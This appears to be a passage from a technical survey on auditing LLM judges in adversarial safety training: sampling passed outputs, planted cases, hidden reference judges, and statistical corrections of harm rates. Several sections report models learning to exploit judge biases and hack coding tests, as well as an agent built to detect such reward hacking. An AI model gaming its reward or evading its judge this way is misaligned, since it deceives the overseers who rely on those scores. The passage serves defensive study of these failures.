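The most important check is to have people label a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. In the worked example, the judge passes 9,040 outputs before training, and 220 of them (2.4%) are harmful, so a random sample of 300 should contain about seven harmful outputs. If people find none in a sample of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is about $3/n$ when none of $n$ labeled outputs is harmful.

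Seven harms are enough to show that the judge misses some, but too few to estimate precisely how many. The 95% interval for 7 out of 300 is about 0.9% to 4.8%, which corresponds to 85 to 430 missed harms. Since the judge caught 780, it could be missing 10% to 36% of all harms. Even if the sample had contained no harms, the judge could still have missed up to about 90, a tenth of the total.

#### Sampling where harm is likely

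*Stratified sampling* divides the passed outputs into groups and samples some groups more heavily. Suppose the developer runs candidate B, the second judge from the earlier example, on the 9,040 passed outputs, and B also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 290 outputs, of which 114 are harmful. The other 8,750 include 106 harmful ones. The table shows three ways to use 300 labels.

| Labels on outputs that B flags | Labels on the rest | Harms found, on average | Margin of error on the total of 220 |
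|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 (a plain random sample) | about 290 | 7 | ±155 |
| 40 | 260 | 19 | ±120 |
| 100 | 200 | 42 | ±135 |

Labeling 100 items that B flagged finds six times as many harms as labeling 100 random items, which helps with repairing the judge. It improves the estimate much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large group where harm is rare. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found similarly modest savings. Stratified sampling reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9% compared with uniform sampling, in a case where the model predicted human ratings far better in one group than in the other.

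Answers could also be grouped by form, such as stories or refusals followed by compliance, with extra labels for forms that have high exposure. Answers that fit none of the groups still need labels, because a blind spot nobody has thought of will be found there.

However the outputs are grouped, the auditor has to weight each label by the size of its group. Finding 42 harmful outputs among 300 labeled ones doesn't mean that 14% of all passed outputs are harmful. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* gives this warning about its own deliberately unbalanced sample.

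*SARSteer* (2025), which describes a defense for models that process audio, shows how much the weighting can matter. Its annotators labeled 500 stratified outputs and found 3 harmful outputs among the 274 the judge had passed and 43 false alarms among the 226 it had flagged. The paper gives the false-negative rate as 3/500 and concludes that the judge overestimates risk. But if the same proportions held for a safer model, and the judge flagged 500 of its 10,000 outputs, about 405 of the flagged outputs and 104 of the passed ones would be harmful. The judge would then miss about a fifth of the harmful outputs, and the true rate of harm would be slightly above the measured 5%. Both estimates are uncertain because they rely on only 3 harmful outputs found among those the judge passed.

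The annotators in that audit didn't know the judge's verdicts, which is good practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form showed annotators the verdict, which makes them more likely to agree with it.

#### Spot checks on confident verdicts

Random spot checks can find harmful outputs that a judge confidently passes. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) send a reviewer every verdict below a confidence threshold, plus a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. An error found in a spot check counts $1/\gamma$ times because it stands for similar errors that nobody checked. It also raises the threshold, so people review more verdicts.

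Over a long run, the share of errors that escape review approaches a limit the developer chooses. The gap from that limit is guaranteed to be at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)$ divided by the expected number of errors, where $\eta$ is the step size for moving the threshold and $\gamma$ is the spot-check rate. With 5% spot checks and a step size of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 errors but 14 points for the worked example's 220 missed harms. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are few errors. It also assumes that reviewers are always right. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on screening harmful requests, but not inside a training loop.

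#### Planted cases

An auditor can also mix outputs whose harmfulness is known into the stream that the judge grades, while keeping them out of the model's updates. If the judge catches 5 of 50 planted harmful stories, the developer learns its detection rate for such stories without searching for real ones. The planted mix is artificial, so these rates don't give the overall missed-harm rate. Arunkumar and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this check, with pairs of known quality, to predict training failures.

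Auditors can also plant cases that nothing should pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds to each test suite about one case whose reference answer no honest analysis could produce. A pass suggests that the system under test has obtained the hidden answers. A safety loop could include an attack goal that no reply can meet, such as extracting a password that the target never received. A recorded success would point to a fault in the judge or the software.

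*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that passing a planted case is a warning sign, not proof of cheating, since coincidence or a badly written case can also cause it. A selective exploit may also avoid the planted cases. The paper recommends reporting how often planted cases detect real problems and how often they raise false alarms, separately from ordinary accuracy.

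#### From verdict to reward

A correct verdict has no effect if the software ignores it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a company's food-ordering agent with an automated quality gate. People read all the transcripts from 100 conversations and confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had flagged none.

The language-model judge's notes had often described the defects, with a suspected bug noted in 125 of 220 conversations. Of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart, 113 ended up under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. The gate didn't use these scores, since it failed a conversation only for crashes, missing replies or violations of a few fixed rules. This wasn't a safety task, but a developer could easily find a similar fault in a safety loop by sending a few plainly harmful outputs through the whole system and checking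 that the reward changes.

### The training data

The attacks selected for training form a small set, so checking them takes little work. In the second round of the worked example, a reviewer who read 50 of them would find about 39 failed attacks, easily enough to stop the developer from training on the set.

The discarded data also needs sampling. A system may discard attacks that the judge marked as failures, near-duplicates, attacks that it considers solved, and examples on which judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that filtering out disagreements can remove cases where one judge correctly flagged a safety problem that the others missed. Sampling each group separately would show which rule discards examples of real harm. The case for this check rests on reasoning alone.

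The example answers used to train a model before reinforcement learning are also worth auditing. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study in which 1.2% of these examples contained hacking. Two of the six models trained on the set began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. At that rate, a random sample of 300 examples should contain three or four hacks.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a way to find faulty test programs with little effort. By sampling 16 answers to each coding problem, they predicted which tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved rewards. A safety team could similarly sample several answers to each attack and concentrate its labels on attacks where people find harm among the answers the grader passed. But labeling cannot reveal a subject missing from the attacks, so the auditor should also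 compare the data with the list of harms the target is supposed to avoid.

### The training run

Rewards can rise during training while the quality of the model's outputs falls. In small-scale experiments, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that auditors can't determine how correctness changed from the training record alone, because the same record can fit different histories. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a test, run outside training, in which the share of wrong answers a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model it graded became stronger.

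An auditor who tracks only the share of passed outputs that are harmful could draw the wrong conclusion about the judge. In the worked example, that share falls from 2.4% to 1.7% during training, while the judge's missed-harm rate, the share of harmful outputs that it passes, rises from 22% to 75%. Calculating the missed-harm rate also requires labels on flagged outputs, to measure how much harm the judge still catches.

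#### A hidden reference judge

A check that takes less effort is to have a second judge grade the current model without affecting its reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger reference judge from another model family regraded the model's answers every 20 training steps. The researchers tracked the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the reference judge rejected. A widening gap is more informative than a large one, because a constant bias in either judge shifts its scores by a fixed amount.

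In the worked example, the training judge's measured harm rate falls from 9.6% to 2.5%. Candidate B, with the same 2% false-alarm rate, would measure a fall from 7.6% to 3.1%. The training judge's rate starts above B's and ends below it, which should prompt a closer look. Candidate A has the same blind spot as the training judge, so its rate would also fall from 9.6% to 2.5%, and comparing the two would not reveal the problem. The reference judge is also a less independent check if the developer uses its scores to choose settings or checkpoints.

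#### An agent that reads the training log

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent to detect reward hacking. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions, and added a bonus to the judge's score for one superficial feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the agent flagged all six.

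The agent could read the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it appeared at different steps, and searched for the point where it began to spread. This cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read a few answers from each of 16 steps, without comparing steps, missed three of the six runs.

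The test included only hacked runs, so an agent that always raised an alarm would also have scored six out of six. Unlike such an agent, this one usually placed the start of the hacking close to the reference point. But its false-alarm rate is unknown, and testing it on the two runs without hacking would have been an obvious first step. Wang and colleagues also caution that most of the shortcuts in their case studies left visible traces in the wording or layout.

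For safety, the larger gap is that the agent looks for behaviors that become more common during training. It might well notice if a target began to answer everything in stories. Neither the agent nor a person using the same method is likely to notice harm that survives training but doesn't increase. In the worked example, disguised harm falls slightly, from 200 outputs to 180.

#### Which rewarded answers to check

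A developer can also use a more accurate check to correct rewards during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to do this when the check is too expensive to run on every answer. GRPO reinforces a wrongly rewarded answer most strongly when few other answers in its group are rewarded. In a group of 16, such an answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one rewarded, about 1 if half are, and 0.25 if 15 are. They therefore checked the groups with the fewest rewarded answers first.

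On LeetCode programming problems, the targeted checks cut hacking from about a quarter of answers to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order with the same budget rule left hacking at 36% to 52% late in training. In an arithmetic environment, the targeted checks used 28% as many labels as a full audit, and accuracy stayed within about two points of what the full audit achieved.

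The size of the penalty also mattered. A caught hack's reward was lowered to as far below an ordinary failure's reward as it had originally been above it. When a caught hack instead received the same reward as an ordinary failure, checking these groups first worked no better than checking random ones.

In a safety loop, following the same rule would mean using the accurate check on attacks where the judge flagged nearly every answer and passed one or two. Li and colleagues assume that this check is reliable, but a reliable check is much easier to build for code than for harmful text.

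### The final model

The final test produces a measured attack success rate, and the usual way to correct it for the judge's mistakes is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from epidemiology. If $f$ is the judge's false-alarm rate and $m$ its missed-harm rate, then

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

The denominator is $J$, the index that determined how strongly random errors weaken training. Before training, the worked example gives $(0.096 - 0.02)/0.76 = 10\%$, the true rate. After training, using the same error rates gives $(0.0252 - 0.02)/0.76$, or about 0.7%, when the true rate is 2.2%, because the judge now misses a much larger share of the remaining harm.

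Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula partly because it stays accurate when the harm rate changes. It does so only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and adversarial training can change both the harm rate and the error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that on biology questions one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could then identify the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them. Comparing one target before and after training requires the same precaution.

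#### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Fresh error rates remove the bias but may leave an estimate too uncertain to use. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{n_1}\right]$$

where $p$ is the measured rate over $n$ outputs, $\theta$ is the corrected rate, and people have labeled $n_0$ harmless and $n_1$ harmful outputs. With 100 labels of each kind, the worked example's rate before training is 10%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. After training it is 2.2%, give or take more than 11 points, mainly because $J$ has fallen to 0.23. Collecting 100 harmful outputs at random from the trained target would also take about 4,500 labels.

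Labeling 200 random outputs and counting the harmful ones would give a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when adding a judge improves on human labels alone. A judge that errs equally often on harmful and harmless outputs needs a $J$ of at least 0.71, even in the most favorable case. By their formula, at a harm rate of 2%, such a judge would have to err on less than about 2% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones. None of the seven judges they tested on a chatbot comparison benchmark was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

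The correction can also produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one data set fell below zero because one of the error rates was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero and resamples both its data and the judge's error rates to get an interval. In a safety test, such a zero could be dangerously reassuring. In the worked example, estimating the false-alarm rate at 3% instead of 2% would reduce the trained target's corrected harm rate to zero.

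#### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the harm rate in a random sample labeled by people, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the judge's flag rates on all outputs and on that sample. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the original method and is chosen from the data in a later version. Suppose people label 300 outputs from the trained target and find 7 harmful, while the judge flags 8 of those 300 and 2.5% of all outputs. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated harm rate is 7/300 + 2.5% − 8/300, or about 2.2%.

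The judge helps more when its verdicts follow the human labels more closely. With the best $\lambda$, 300 labels would be about as informative as 700 before training, but only about as informative as 315 after it. The original method would then be less precise than the labels alone. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the later version more efficient than Rogan–Gladen. Both need fresh labels for the trained target's outputs.

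*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports only results based on at least 15 human labels, because its method can do worse than plain counting when there are very few labels. Fifteen is still far too few for rare harm, because at a harm rate of 2.2%, a sample of 15 would contain no harmful cases about 70% of the time.

#### The size of the improvement and the rarest harms

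To measure how much training helped, a developer has to recheck the grades of both the trained and untrained models. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard for its main safety results, then had a second judge regrade the trained model's 400 answers to HarmBench requests. The second judge flagged 13 of the 338 answers that Llama Guard had passed. Llama Guard had rated the untrained model's answer unsafe and the trained model's answer safe on 252 requests. The second judge also rated the trained model's answer safe on 246 of these, but it rated the untrained model's answer unsafe on only 146 of those 246. The trained model therefore looks about as safe as reported, but the improvement may be smaller.

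Checking one answer per request can also miss harm that a model produces only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers to 313 harmful requests and found harmful answers to significantly more of them than with one answer each. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm means about one harmful answer a day. To estimate such small chances, the paper uses *importance sampling*, which samples from a deliberately unsafe model and weights each answer by how likely the target model is to write it. This works only if the unsafe model misbehaves in the same ways as the target. A judge still decides which answers are harmful, so extra samples don't reveal the harm it misses.

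### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training on mathematics and code. Adapted to a safety loop, it would include:

- the judge's version, prompt and cutoff in each of its jobs, and the share of outputs it could not grade
- the definition of harm that the judge and the human labelers used
- missed-harm and false-alarm rates, with intervals, on the target's own outputs at the start and end of training, separately for different kinds of harm
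- how many passed outputs people read, how the auditor chose them, and how the judge did on planted cases
- the human-labeled harm rate beside the training reward, for the best and final versions of the target, with the number of runs
- final results from a judge that had no part in training, refusals of harmless requests, and results for more than one family of models
- the verdicts and human labels themselves, where publishing them is safe

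The table gives the main checks and the evidence for each. The label counts are the ones used in the examples above.

| Stage | Check | Cost | Remaining gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Read rewarded attacks from early and late rounds | Human labels in each round | Attacks it never tried | Reasoned |
| Attacker | Run the late attacker against the original target | Computing time | Attacker may have specialized | Reasoned |
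| Judge | Label a random sample of passed outputs | 300 labels | Harm in under about 1% of passed outputs | Recorded outputs, including safety |
| Judge | Review doubtful verdicts and spot-check the rest | Depends on the error limit | Weak guarantee when errors are rare | Recorded outputs, including safety |
| Judge | Plant outputs of known harmfulness | Writing the cases | Forms that nobody planted | Reasoned for safety loops |
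| Training data | Sample selected and discarded attacks | About 50 labels per group | Subjects missing from the attacks | Reasoned |
| Training run | Regrade with a hidden reference judge | Second grading every 20 steps | Errors that both judges share | During training, not on safety |
| Training run | Have an agent read the log | About $0.05 per run | Harm that survives without spreading | Logs of runs with planted biases |
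| Training run | Recheck groups with few rewarded answers | 28% of a full audit's labels | Errors in the accurate check | During training, on coding and arithmetic |
| Final model | Label a random sample directly | 200 to 300 labels | Very rare harm | Trained safety models, in *MART* |
| Final model | Sample each request many times | Computing time | Harm that the judge misses | Finished models, on safety |
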